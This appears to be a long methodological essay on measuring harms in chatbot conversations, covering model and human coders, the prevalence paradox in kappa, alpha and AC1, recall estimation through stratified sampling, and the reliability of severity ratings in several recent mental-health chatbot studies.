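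Researchers who wanted a particular answer could nearly always get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. Limiting the choice to the seven best models still allowed a false finding for 70% of the hypotheses with no real difference. Researchers who score messages from 0 to 10 can also adjust the cutoff.

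The test is strict. If the human codes give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's give 0.06, that counts as a wrong conclusion, even though the two sets of codes may be almost identical. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold. The models are also old, and the researchers limited answers to 20 tokens (words or parts of words), which left no room for a written rationale. But they also dropped texts on which the human coders disagreed, so the tasks were easier than deciding whether a user is deluded. For these reasons, the 31% can't be used to predict how a current model would do at coding chat logs.

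Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them. If a finding about chatbots holds across three models and several wordings of the codebook, readers can at least rule out a lucky choice of settings as the explanation.

The team also compared ways of using human codes. False findings occurred about 10% of the time with 100 human codes and no model, and 30% to 40% of the time when researchers mixed human and model codes without a correction. Design-based supervised learning and a similar method brought false findings down to the expected level, but the share of real differences they missed rose by up to 60 percentage points, because an accurate margin of error is wide when people have coded only a few texts.

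### When a model may replace a human coder

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that a model only has to be as good a choice as hiring another person, since no human coder is perfect. In their test, at least three people code the same 50 to 100 items. The researchers leave out one person at a time and compare how well that person and the model each agree with the remaining coders. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper. It passes if, by a statistical test, it does at least as well as half or more of the people.

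At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets. This count is generous, because the researchers tried six models with four kinds of prompt and a single success was enough for a dataset to count.

This test needs the same people to code every item, so it can't be used for a study like Moore's, where a pool of seven people supplied three codes per message. The panel test that Omar and colleagues ran on DICES suits such cases because it doesn't depend on who supplied each code. It repeatedly replaces one of three human codes with the model's and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if there is enough confidence that disagreement rises by less than 10%. If three people have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha with the model's codes included has to stay above 0.56.

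Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 71 of 201 pairings (35%) passed the test. The pass rate rose to 47% when each model used the prompt that suited it best. More accurate models seem more likely to pass. On a set of images with known answers, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The models' success depended heavily on the task. No model passed the hate speech task with the standard prompt. On a dataset about loneliness, the three human coders had an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one of them with the best model lowered it to 0.61. A model may therefore apply a code quite differently from people who agree with each other almost perfectly.

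Omar and colleagues find that about 100 items are often enough, and advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2. When agreement is below about 0.1, even a model that answers at random can pass. Moore's team had 560 checked messages but only 20 per code, so it could not test the codes separately. On the grand significance code, agreement among its coders was 0.17, which is too low for the test to mean much, however many messages were checked.

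A model that passes can still produce a misleading total. If one person in a team of human coders finds grand significance too readily, this affects only the messages that person codes, and a stricter colleague may balance it. The same habit in a single model affects every message, so researchers would still need people to code a random sample to measure the habit and correct for it.

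## What an agreement score shows when harms are rare

The worst harms appear in very few messages. For codes that rare, two well-known agreement coefficients can give 0.50 and 0.99 for the same data. Yet researchers often count a code if its agreement score is above a threshold, and readers take the count as sound.

### One table, four scores

Suppose two coders check 1,000 chatbot messages for encouragement of self-harm. Both mark the same five messages, each marks five more that the other leaves blank, and neither marks the remaining 985.

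The coders gave the same answer on 990 messages, so raw agreement is 0.99. Each coder answered "absent" 99% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9802. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or just under 0.50.

For Krippendorff's alpha, the coders disagree on 10 of 1,000 messages, so observed disagreement is 0.01. Expected disagreement is calculated from the two coders' pooled answers. *RedactionBench* (2026), a paper on removing sensitive details from text, gives the formula for yes-or-no codes. With 20 "present" and 1,980 "absent" answers, expected disagreement is 2 × 20 × 1,980 / (2,000 × 1,999) = 0.0198. Alpha is 1 − 0.01/0.0198, again just under 0.50.

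The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative to kappa, AC1, in 2001. It has the same form as kappa, but its expected agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of all answers that are "present". Here that is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, so AC1 is (0.99 − 0.0198) / (1 − 0.0198), or 0.99.

The table compares this case with two others that have the same raw agreement.

| | Both mark | Only A | Only B | Neither | Raw | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
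|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare harm | 5 | 5 | 5 | 985 | 0.990 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.990 |
| B never uses the code | 0 | 10 | 0 | 990 | 0.990 | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.990 |
| Common harm | 495 | 5 | 5 | 495 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |

The choice of coefficient matters only when the harm is rare. Raw agreement and AC1 are then the same whether half of each coder's marks match the other's or one coder never used the code.

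### Two notions of chance

Kappa and alpha both compare the coders' agreement with the agreement expected if labels were assigned at random, at the rates seen in the data. Two coders who each labelled a random 1% of messages "present" would agree on about 98% of messages, nearly always on "absent". Real coders who agree on 99% are only about halfway between that level and perfect agreement, so they score about 0.5.

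Gwet assumes instead that coders guess only on messages they find hard, and that each guess is a coin toss. AC1 uses 4 × p × (1 − p) to estimate the share of messages that involve a guess, where p is the share coded as harmful. The estimate here is about 4%. Half of those guesses would match by luck, so AC1 puts chance agreement at only about 2%.

Researchers don't observe either kind of chance agreement. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that the baseline follows from a model of how coders would assign labels if they had no real agreement. Gwet's model is particularly weak for harm codes because it treats a label's rarity as evidence that coders seldom guess, yet encouragement of self-harm could be both rare and hard to recognise.

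For rare codes, you can also interpret kappa and alpha without imagining random coders, because they are very close to positive agreement. Positive agreement is twice the number of messages both coders marked, divided by the total number of marks they made. In the first case that is 10/20, or 0.50, so if one coder marks a message, there is a 50% chance that the other marked it too.

Two people marking 1% of messages at random would both mark about one message in 10,000, but these coders both marked five in 1,000. They agree far more often than chance would produce, so the score doesn't mean that half the marks were guesses. They still disagree about most of the 15 messages that at least one of them marked.

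The disagreement can also change the published percentage. Each coder alone would report harm in 1% of messages. If the team resolves disagreements by keeping only the marks both coders made, the figure is 0.5%, and if it keeps every mark, the figure is 1.5%. The published figure can therefore vary threefold even when raw agreement is 0.99.

### The published dispute

In two 1990 papers, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called it a paradox that coders could agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa. Researchers now often call this the prevalence paradox. Feinstein and Cicchetti recommended reporting agreement on "present" and on "absent" separately. In the first case, those figures are 0.50 and 0.995, and together they describe the coders' agreement better than any single coefficient.

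Moons and Vandervieren explain that Gwet rejects kappa's calculation of chance agreement because it uses every rating, as though coders had assigned all of them at random. They also quote a 2002 reply by Helena Kraemer and colleagues that high reliability is very difficult to achieve for any measure when the subjects are all much alike. On this view, a low kappa is a correct result, because coders who see 990 harmless messages have had few chances to show that they can tell harmful ones apart.

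Krippendorff has defended alpha in a similar way. When critics published a long list of paradoxes in 2013, he replied that most came from misleading language. He has also argued that data with little variation contain little information about reliability. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), he writes that an alpha of 0 means that coders cannot distinguish among units, or that they assign values at random.

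Much of the dispute is about what reliability means. *Do not force agreement* (2016) defends the researcher Guangchao Charles Feng against Krippendorff. It holds that reliability coefficients indicate agreement between coders, and that Krippendorff once treated "reliability" and "agreement" as synonyms. If reliability is just agreement, 0.99 is a fair score for the first case. But research on rare harms depends on the ability to separate harmful messages from harmless ones, and 0.50 is a much fairer score if reliability means that ability.

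*Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that complaints about kappa and alpha have grown since 2013. It also cites a comparison in which 20 agreement indices gave significantly different results on the same datasets. A researcher who calculated several agreement scores and published only the highest could make almost any rare code look reliable.

AC1's supporters also value its stability. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations from 2022 in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. According to Gwet's software site, AgreeStat, the standard error of a two-coder kappa stays above 0.3 for some patterns of answers, no matter how many units the coders read.

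That instability reflects how little the coders have been tested on harmful messages. In the first case, kappa depends almost entirely on the 15 marked messages, and a 95% confidence interval for positive agreement runs from about 0.26 to 0.74. If each coder had missed a different one of the five shared messages, kappa would have fallen to 0.33. AC1 would still have been 0.99, because it depends mostly on the 985 messages that neither coder marked. *Multi-Label Agreement* also cites a warning by Vach and Gerke (2023) that AC1 cannot simply be substituted for kappa, since it measures agreement under a different model.

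The same problem can arise when most answers are positive. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, two people checked samples of the automated results and judged most of them correct. In some samples, one of the two gave the same answer every time, so kappa was 0.000. The study describes kappa as deflated and relies on the high raw agreement and AC1.

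Kappa is always zero when one coder gives every item the same label and the other doesn't. The first coder may have been right every time, but the sample can't show whether they would have noticed an error. Because the study reports all three scores, readers can at least recognise this situation, which they couldn't do from AC1 alone.

### Missed cases in a validation sample

If a random sample contains too few harmful messages, researchers can add more. Those who use a model coder often do this by checking messages that the model has marked, plus a few random ones. Moore and colleagues drew ten of each for every code. This uses people's time well and measures precision, the share of the model's marks that people uphold, but it gives almost no information about recall, the share of harmful messages that the model marks.

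If coder A in the first case is a model and coder B is the human reference, the model marked ten messages, five correctly, and missed five others, so its precision and recall are both 50%. Researchers could find the precision by checking the ten marked messages. If they also checked ten random messages from the 1,000 to look for missed cases, they would find an average of 10 × 5/1,000 = 0.05. About 19 in 20 such checks would find none, and the researchers would then calculate a recall of 100%.

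A model that missed 45 cases instead of five would have a recall of just 10%, but ten random unmarked messages would still include no missed case 63% of the time. After finding none in ten, researchers can say with 95% confidence only that the model missed the harm in no more than about 28% of unmarked messages.

A better design uses the model's own scores to choose which messages people read. Suppose a model has scored 100,000 messages from 0 to 10 and marks those that score 7 or higher. The researchers divide the log into marked messages, near misses that scored 3 to 6, and messages that scored 0 to 2. They then draw a random sample from each group, and people read the samples without seeing the scores.

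| Group | Messages in log | Read | Harmful | Estimated cases in log | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 500 | 431–569 |
| Near misses | 4,000 | 300 | 30 | 400 | 284–557 |
| All others | 95,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0–724 |

The best estimate of recall in this invented example is 500/900, or 56%. But the last group is so large that 500 clean messages from it can't rule out another 724 harmful ones. If there were that many, recall would be 31%. These intervals (calculated by Wilson's method, which works for small counts) assume that messages are independent. If most of the harmful messages came from two or three users, the uncertainty would be greater.

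Researchers can narrow the last interval by reading more messages or by finding a better way to divide the group. A second model with a different prompt, a keyword search and users' complaints could point to messages that the first model missed. In each case, researchers need to record each message's chance of selection so that they can weight the results back to the whole log.

Researchers can't assume that a kappa from a sample enriched with harmful messages will hold for the full log. Suppose two coders each recognise 90% of harmful messages and wrongly mark 1% of harmless ones, with independent errors. If half the messages in the sample are harmful, their kappa will be about 0.80. In a log where 0.5% are harmful, it will be about 0.28, even though their error rates are the same. The strongest reason to be careful with kappa is that it depends on the set of messages as well as the coders.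 The coders' recall and false-positive rate are more useful for predicting how they will do on another log.

### Where the thresholds come from

Two sets of thresholds dominate. Krippendorff's 1980 textbook recommended relying on codes with a reliability above 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. He and his colleagues had adopted much the same rule in a 1969 study of violence on television. The second set is a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977:

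| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0.01–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Neither set of thresholds comes from a calculation of how much error a study can tolerate. Landis and Koch described their divisions as arbitrary. The two sets also conflict, because a kappa of 0.62 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but too low even for tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule.

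How much disagreement a threshold permits depends on how common the code is. If coders use a code on half of all messages, an alpha of 0.80 means that they disagree on 10% of messages. If the code is very rare, the same alpha means that about one in five of each coder's marks has no match from the other. At an alpha of 0.667, the share is one in three. That might be acceptable for comparing two chatbots with very different rates of harm, but a company that ends a conversation whenever a coder marks it would need a stricter threshold.

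Using the same labels for different coefficients adds to the problem. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) applies the Landis and Koch scale to both kappa and AC1. Its coders agreed on 95% of decisions on average, which gave a "moderate" kappa and an AC1 of 0.945, and the paper gives more weight to the AC1 result. But Landis and Koch wrote their labels 24 years before AC1 existed. Applied to AC1, their scale also puts a coder who never uses a rare code in "almost perfect" agreement with one who does.

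### Dropping the codes that score badly

A minimum agreement score at least gives researchers a rule for which codes to leave out. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations in which a simulated user told one of 17 chatbots about suicidal thoughts and then refused its suggestions to seek outside help. A language model coded the replies, and one member of the team independently coded 100 of them. The researchers analysed only the codes on which the model and the person had a kappa above 0.60.

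The team kept ten codes, with kappas from 0.68 to 0.88. The person and the model agreed best on plain features of the text, such as whether the chatbot asked what was stopping the user from seeking help. The codes the team dropped included the kind of person or service the chatbot recommended (0.54) and whether it accepted the user's wish to talk to nobody else (0.28).

The prevalence paradox probably doesn't explain the 0.28, because the team deliberately oversampled replies that the model had marked for this behaviour, drawing 32 of the original 111 from them. The definition is a likelier cause. It doesn't count "We can keep talking" as acceptance, but it does count telling users that they don't have to call anyone. Since only one person coded the replies, it is unclear whether the model misapplied the definition or whether two people would have disagreed as well.

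Dropping the code was better than publishing a percentage that nobody could interpret, but it left out a harm close to the study's main subject, a chatbot encouraging a suicidal person to confide only in it. If researchers routinely drop such codes, published results will be skewed towards harms marked by obvious words in the text, like the name of a crisis line.

A code just above the threshold is not much more reliable than one just below it. Among the codes that were kept, the lowest kappa was 0.68, for whether the chatbot presented itself as the user's support. With about 100 replies, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.54 to 0.82. Yet this code is the basis for one of the study's main findings, that chatbots which stopped recommending outside help sooner more often presented themselves as the user's support.

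Nepal and colleagues also tested the codes by giving 200 replies to three other models. The study's own model coded the chatbot as presenting itself as support in 35% of replies, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 14.5%. The gap is approximate because Claude's output was unreadable for 69 of the replies. The two models also ranked the chatbots differently, with a correlation of only 0.51. A kappa of 0.68 against one person therefore did not guarantee that another coder would reach a similar total.

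Researchers can sometimes repair a code instead of dropping it. Nepal's human coder noticed that some replies guessed at an obstacle to seeking help and addressed it, for example by saying that a crisis line was free, instead of asking about obstacles. The team split the code in two on the human coder's sheet and compared only the "asking" part with the model's answers. Agreement was 99%, with a kappa of 0.88. Because the team made this change after seeing some of the replies, a new sample would give a fairer test.

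Moore and colleagues kept all 28 of their codes, including one with low agreement. For that code, which covers chatbots misrepresenting their abilities, kappa was 0.45 among the human coders and only 0.08 between the model and the human majority. They warn that coding errors like these could change their results substantially. A reader who sees only the headline percentages would not know which codes this warning applies to most.

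The best rule is probably to choose a minimum agreement score before calculating any, and to name every code that falls below it, along with its score. Nepal's team named two of the codes that failed, which is more than many studies do. But it did not register a protocol, so readers can't confirm that it chose its minimum of 0.60 in advance.

### When coders also choose the passages

So far, the coders have all judged the same predefined units. If they choose which words to mark, they can disagree about where a passage begins and ends, or whether to code it at all.

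*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) studied Reddit posts by people who had turned to chatbots while in emotional distress. Three of the researchers marked spans of text in 100 posts, using eight broad codes and 27 finer ones. The team matched spans from different coders if they shared a sequence of at least three tokens and were each other's best match. All three coders had marked 113 of the resulting 216 units, and two had marked the other 103. Alpha was 0.558 for the broad codes and 0.481 for the finer ones.

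Even those scores probably overstate agreement, because they leave out passages that only one coder marked. Suppose coder A marks 12 passages and coder B marks eight. Six passages were marked by both, and the coders chose the same code for five of them. Agreement on those six passages is 83%. But the coders marked 14 different passages between them and agreed on only five, or 36%.

The agreement score also depends on the matching rule. Three shared tokens could be as little as "I felt like", so the rule might pair two coders who were marking different points in the same sentence. A stricter rule would remove such pairs but also discard more real overlaps. Researchers can address both problems by reporting how many spans had no match and repeating the calculation with several minimum overlap lengths. They could also divide each post into sentences beforehand and have everyone code every sentence.

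Varadarajan and colleagues describe their agreement as "low-to-fair", although Landis and Koch would call both figures moderate. They treated the codebook as a framework for analysis, not as a reliable classification, and used it to write a survey for 202 people who had sought emotional support from chatbots. This is a sensible use of codes with an alpha of about 0.5, because the survey percentages come from the participants' own answers and the coders' disagreements do not affect them directly.

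### Raw agreement of 45%

In the companion-app study by Nguyen and colleagues, alpha and raw agreement also don't fit together for codes other than divorce. Rare codes normally have very high raw agreement and a lower alpha, a pattern known as the prevalence paradox. Several of the rarest codes in this study show the reverse, with a respectable alpha and very low raw agreement.

| Code | Alpha | Raw agreement | Confirmed cases |
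|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | 0.612 | 45.0% | 1 |
| Disassociation | 0.730 | 55.6% | 1 |
| Compulsive return | 0.531 | 56.2% | 1 |
| Autonomy loss | 0.716 | 57.6% | 2 |
| No need to talk to others | 0.663 | 58.5% | 5 |

The study defines raw agreement as the percentage of present-or-absent decisions on which coders gave the same answer. This percentage can't have been calculated over all 12,726 user turns, because 45% agreement on boundary violation would then mean that coders disagreed on about 7,000 turns, and the code has only one confirmed case.

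If alpha and raw agreement come from the same decisions, raw agreement must be at least halfway between alpha and 1. This is because two answers drawn from a pool of yes and no answers differ at most about half the time, so expected disagreement can't be much above 0.5. For boundary violation, raw agreement would have to be at least 81%. Of the 36 codes with scores, 33 fail this test, including common ones such as trusting the chatbot's personal advice.

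The low figures, like the one for the divorce code, could come from counting only the turns that at least one coder marked, but not every figure in the column can have been calculated that way. Raw agreement for sharing one's private life, the most frequent code, is 92.5%. If that covered only marked turns, alpha would be about 0.95, but the study reports 0.71.

The alphas may be correct despite the mismatch, but with so few cases, even correct alphas are weak evidence of reliability. Suppose two coders both mark the same turn and no others. Their alpha is 1. If one coder also marks a second turn, alpha falls to about 0.67. If the other coder then marks a different extra turn, it falls to about 0.50. An alpha of 0.612 on a code with one confirmed case could therefore depend on a couple of marks.

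Nguyen and colleagues write that their table of scores gives the number of units behind each estimate, but it lists confirmed cases instead. For each code and each pair of coders, they could publish how many turns both coders marked, how many only one marked, and how many neither marked. Those counts contain no private text, and readers could use them to calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

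## Whether coders can agree on severity

The codes in the previous section were either present or absent. Coders who also rate how severe a harm is can disagree in more ways, and sometimes the scale causes the disagreement.

### What one number mixes

Suppose a woman who takes lithium for bipolar disorder tells a chatbot that she feels wonderful and wants to stop taking it. The chatbot replies, "You know your own body best." Five coders rate this reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe). The first gives it a 5 because a manic episode could cost the woman her job or her life. The second gives it a 2 because she will probably ask her doctor before doing anything. The third gives it a 3 because she could start taking the tablets again. The fourth gives it a 4 because of her illness, but would have given it a 1 if she had been talking about vitamins. The fifth reads on, sees that she took her tablets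 as usual that evening, and gives it a 1.

All five could agree on the facts and still disagree on the rating, because each has rated something different: the size of the harm, its likelihood, whether it is reversible, how vulnerable the user is, or whether any harm actually happened. More practice with the scale won't help them until someone decides which of these the scale measures. A single number also hides important differences. A small chance of a death and a near-certain sleepless night might both be rated "moderate", but a developer should respond to them very differently.

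Written descriptions of severity levels can also mix severity with likelihood. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate chatbot replies for severity, defined as the magnitude of the harm that could follow, and separately for likelihood. But their second-worst severity level describes long-term deterioration as "probable", and their second-best covers tips that are "very unlikely to hurt". The psychiatrists' severity and likelihood scores correlated at 0.914. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists relied on an overall sense of risk, but the wording of the levels could have produced some of the correlation.

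Medical scales keep more of these judgements apart. Clinicians use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale to grade suicidal thoughts in five steps, from a wish to be dead to a specific plan with intent to carry it out. After an attempt, they rate the physical damage and, if there was little or none, they also rate how lethal the attempt could have been. In cancer trials, doctors use the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events to grade medical problems during treatment on a scale from 1 (mild) to 5 (death). The grade depends largely on what care the patient needed, such as urgent treatment, and what they could no longer do, such as get dressed alone. Doctors judge separately whether the drug caused the problem.

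Neither the Columbia scale nor side-effect grading fits a chatbot's reply. The Columbia scale grades the person's state, and Jafari and colleagues used it that way to guide them in writing prompts about suicide at three levels of severity. Side-effect grades describe harm that has already happened to a patient, which a chat log rarely shows.

*A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (Scheuerman et al., 2021) is based on interviews and card sorting with 52 people. It distinguishes four types of harm: physical, emotional, relational and financial. It also lists eight considerations that affect severity, including intent, urgency, scale and the victim's vulnerability. The framework is more useful for deciding what coders should record separately than as a severity scale.

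### Coefficients for ordered levels

Plain kappa counts a disagreement between "none" and "severe" the same as one between "none" and "mild". Three other coefficients account for the size of the disagreement.

Weighted kappa gives larger gaps more weight. Researchers often use the square of the number of levels between two answers, so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one:

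weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap observed / average squared gap expected by chance)

Ordinal alpha is the version of Krippendorff's alpha for ordered levels. It bases the distance between two levels on how many of the coders' ratings lie between them, so researchers don't have to assume that the levels are evenly spaced.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies:

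ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance between coders + remaining variance)

Suppose two coders rate 100 replies as none, mild, moderate or severe. In the first two rows of the table, each coder uses every level 25 times, and they disagree on 20 replies. In the third row, coder A rates half the replies "none" and half "mild", and coder B rates every reply one level higher.

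| | Same level | Kappa | Weighted kappa | Ordinal alpha | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 replies, one level apart | 80% | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 20 replies, "none" against "severe" | 80% | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| B always one level higher | 0% | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.005 | 0.34 |

In the third row, the coders put the replies in the same order but have different standards. Alpha is close to zero because it treats coders as interchangeable, and the score a reply gets here depends as much on who rates it as on what it says. Weighted kappa and this form of the ICC penalise the difference less. Another form of the ICC ignores the difference and would give 1, so researchers need to say which form they used.

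Some researchers report how often two coders come within one level of each other, but this figure can be high even when one coder gives every reply the same rating. Suppose that 70 of 100 replies are truly harmless, 15 mild, 10 moderate and 5 severe. A coder who answers "mild" every time is within one level of the truth on 95 of them. Yet that coder gives the right level for only 15 replies and never identifies a severe one, and weighted kappa between the coder's answers and the true levels is zero. Researchers who want an easily understood figure could report how many of the severe replies the coder rated as severe.

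### Scales without described levels

The simplest way to measure severity is to ask coders for an overall impression. This produced almost no agreement in a study of imagined harms. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *FARSIGHT*, tested a tool that helps people anticipate harms from AI applications they are building. Seven coders with experience in responsible AI rated the 989 harms that participants listed, with three coders per harm. They rated severity by choosing one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to the statement that the harm would severely affect the person concerned. Weighted kappa averaged 0.09 for severity and 0.14 for likelihood.

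Each coder had to decide what "severely" meant and had only a brief description of a hypothetical harm to rate. Wang and colleagues report that people could list more harms on their own after using the tool, but that the average severity of those harms did not change. The low agreement weakens the second finding, because with 14 people per tool and ratings this inconsistent, the study could easily have missed a real change in severity.

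Clinicians used a similarly open scale in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). In the framework, SIM-VAIL, one language model plays users with vulnerabilities such as depression, psychosis or insecure attachment, and another rates how the chatbot treats them. To check the ratings, 27 clinicians each read single exchanges of one user message and one reply, and rated the replies from 1 ("safe and appropriate") to 10 ("clearly harmful").

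The clinicians' instructions listed nine kinds of concerning behaviour and gave one example of a safe reply and one of a harmful reply, but they did not describe levels 2 to 9, so clinicians had no guidance on whether recommending a dose of medication was worse than shaming the user. Clinicians were also told to use the full scale, though half of them rated 16 exchanges or fewer. A clinician who happened to get mild exchanges might give a 9 to a reply that a colleague who got worse exchanges would give a 5.

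The validation covered 488 exchanges, and given how many each clinician rated, most were probably rated by only one clinician. If so, the results can show whether clinicians' scores tend to rise with the model's, but not whether two clinicians would give the same reply the same score. The clinicians also may not have been mental health specialists. Of the 11 who disclosed a specialty, nine were family or general doctors, one was an anaesthetist and one chose "other".

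### When nobody checks the levels

Describing every severity level, as Sharma and colleagues did for their four, should leave coders less to interpret. But researchers who describe the levels carefully may still check only whether coders agree that harm is present.

In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) simulated counselling sessions designed to draw harmful replies out of chatbots. The language model GPT-4o-mini then rated the replies on five levels, with a separate description of the levels for each of 28 kinds of harmful behaviour. Two experts checked 100 dialogues but judged only whether each one was harmful. The researchers counted the model's levels 2 to 5 as "harmful" and compared its ratings with the experts' judgments, which gave a kappa of 0.327 for one expert and 0.387 for the other. Because the experts didn't rate severity, this comparison doesn't test whether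 the model can tell level 3 from level 4.

Even the line between harmful and harmless looks unreliable. The published percentages imply that the first expert judged nine of 91 dialogues harmless, and that the model agreed on four of those. The second expert judged 23 of 90 harmless, and the model agreed on nine. Lee and colleagues count a rating of 2 as a clinically significant failure, although the model's instructions label that level "Minimal Concern". Their main result, that between 91% and 99.7% of attacks succeeded on each of eight chatbots, depends on that choice.

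Lee and colleagues also had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judge the replies again to test whether the first model favoured chatbots from its own developer. They found no sign that it did. But the two models agreed on whether a reply was harmful in 41% to 62% of cases, depending on the chatbot, and coin tosses would have agreed with either model about half the time. A percentage of harmful replies that depends this much on the coding model is hard to interpret.

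### Two groups of clinicians

Jafari and colleagues did test the levels and found poor agreement. In the same year, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) reported much better agreement in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. They were checking VERA-MH, a test developed by the mental health company Spring Health to measure how safely chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide.

| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
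|---|---|---|
| Material | 360 single replies to invented prompts | 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Subject | Suicide, psychosis, addiction, ADHD and other conditions | Suicide risk |
| Coders | 3 psychiatrists with different approaches | 6 clinicians at Spring Health, 3 per conversation |
| Preparation | One 90-minute calibration session | Training, calibration and feedback after each 30 conversations |
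| Form | 8 qualities, each with five described levels | 30 items that determine ratings on 5 dimensions |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.203 to 0.209 for separate qualities | 0.77 across all dimensions |

The psychiatrists' ICCs ranged from 0.087 for how well the chatbot stated its limits to 0.295 for active listening. The ICC for severity of harm was 0.186, so less than a fifth of the variation in severity scores came from differences between the replies. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would raise the ICC to 0.406.

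Alpha for severity was −0.001, even lower than the ICC, because the psychiatrists had different standards, like the coders in the third row of the earlier table. Their average severity scores were 4.32, 3.94 and 4.73. They differed much more on boundaries, the quality that covers the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and said in an interview that only an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional deserved a high score. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

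Jafari and colleagues interpret the alpha of −0.203 for boundaries to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. This is probably wrong, because the ICC for the same scores was slightly positive. The psychiatrists weakly agreed about which replies were better, but their average scores differed by as much as 1.69 levels.

The article also contradicts itself about the direction of the harm scale. The results section treats a high score as more harm and concludes that the third psychiatrist, with an average of 4.73, saw the most. In the appendix, however, 5 means "no foreseeable harm" and 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. The methods section also gives 5 as the best score, and the psychiatrists had the full descriptions on screen as they worked. The third psychiatrist therefore almost certainly saw the least harm, which contradicts the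 article's argument that this psychiatrist consistently found the replies both more dangerous and less helpful. The direction of the scale does not affect the agreement scores.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts. Their scores differed from the group's mean by an average of 0.602 of a level for hallucinations and 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The abstract gives suicide and self-harm as the most disputed category, but disagreement was slightly higher for hallucinations in the results. These figures are averages across all eight qualities, including empathy and relevance, so they don't show that severity itself was harder to judge in the most dangerous cases.

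### A checklist in which the worst item counts

Bentley and colleagues' clinicians worked through items describing particular behaviours, and their answers determined a severity rating on each of five dimensions: whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and respected the limits of its role. The possible ratings were "best practice", "suboptimal" (not ideal, but unlikely to hurt anyone directly), "high potential for harm" and "not relevant". The worst item set the rating for its dimension, so a chatbot that gave excellent support but no crisis line when the user needed one would get "high potential for harm" for guidance to human care.

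The three clinicians who rated each conversation gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases. But 27.5% of the disagreements between pairs of clinicians were between the best rating and the worst, more than between any other two ratings. The worst-item rule makes such disagreements likely, because a single serious failure that one clinician notices and another misses will move the rating from best to worst. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that this may undermine the validity of the ratings.

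Using the same form, GPT-4o had an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority rating. A majority rating from three clinicians is steadier than any one clinician's rating, so this doesn't mean that the model was more reliable than a clinician. When the researchers counted the model as one more coder, alpha was 0.76, about the same as among the clinicians alone. Three other models had alphas between 0.77 and 0.82 with the majority rating.

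The model coders have weaknesses that the overall figures don't show. When the clinicians' majority chose "high potential for harm", the four models gave the same rating only 77% to 85% of the time. GPT-4o's agreement with the majority also varied with the chatbot, from 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o itself to 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. GPT-4o may have favoured its own replies, but these may also have been easier to rate, since the clinicians agreed with one another most about them too. During practice coding, the team had found longer and more complex replies harder to rate consistently.

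### Why the results differ

The psychiatrists' replies may have been too similar in severity to produce a high ICC. Suppose coders' scores for a reply vary around its true severity with a standard deviation of 0.6 levels. If the replies' true levels have a standard deviation of 0.3, the ICC is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.6²), or 0.20. If that standard deviation is 1.2 instead, the ICC rises to 0.80, although the coders are no more accurate.

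The average severity scores of 3.94 to 4.73 suggest that most of the replies were close to the harmless end. The psychiatrists were also closer to one another than the ICC suggests. For each chatbot, the psychiatrists' severity scores differed from the group's mean by an average of no more than 0.55 of a level. If two psychiatrists chose 5 and the third chose 4, the average difference would be 0.44. Bentley and colleagues' ratings were spread much more evenly, with 31% best practice, 34% suboptimal and 24% high potential for harm.

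The narrow range probably explains much of the low agreement on severity. It cannot explain why two psychiatrists' average ratings of the same replies differed by 0.79 of a level, or the dispute over boundaries, where one psychiatrist had a rule that another rejected.

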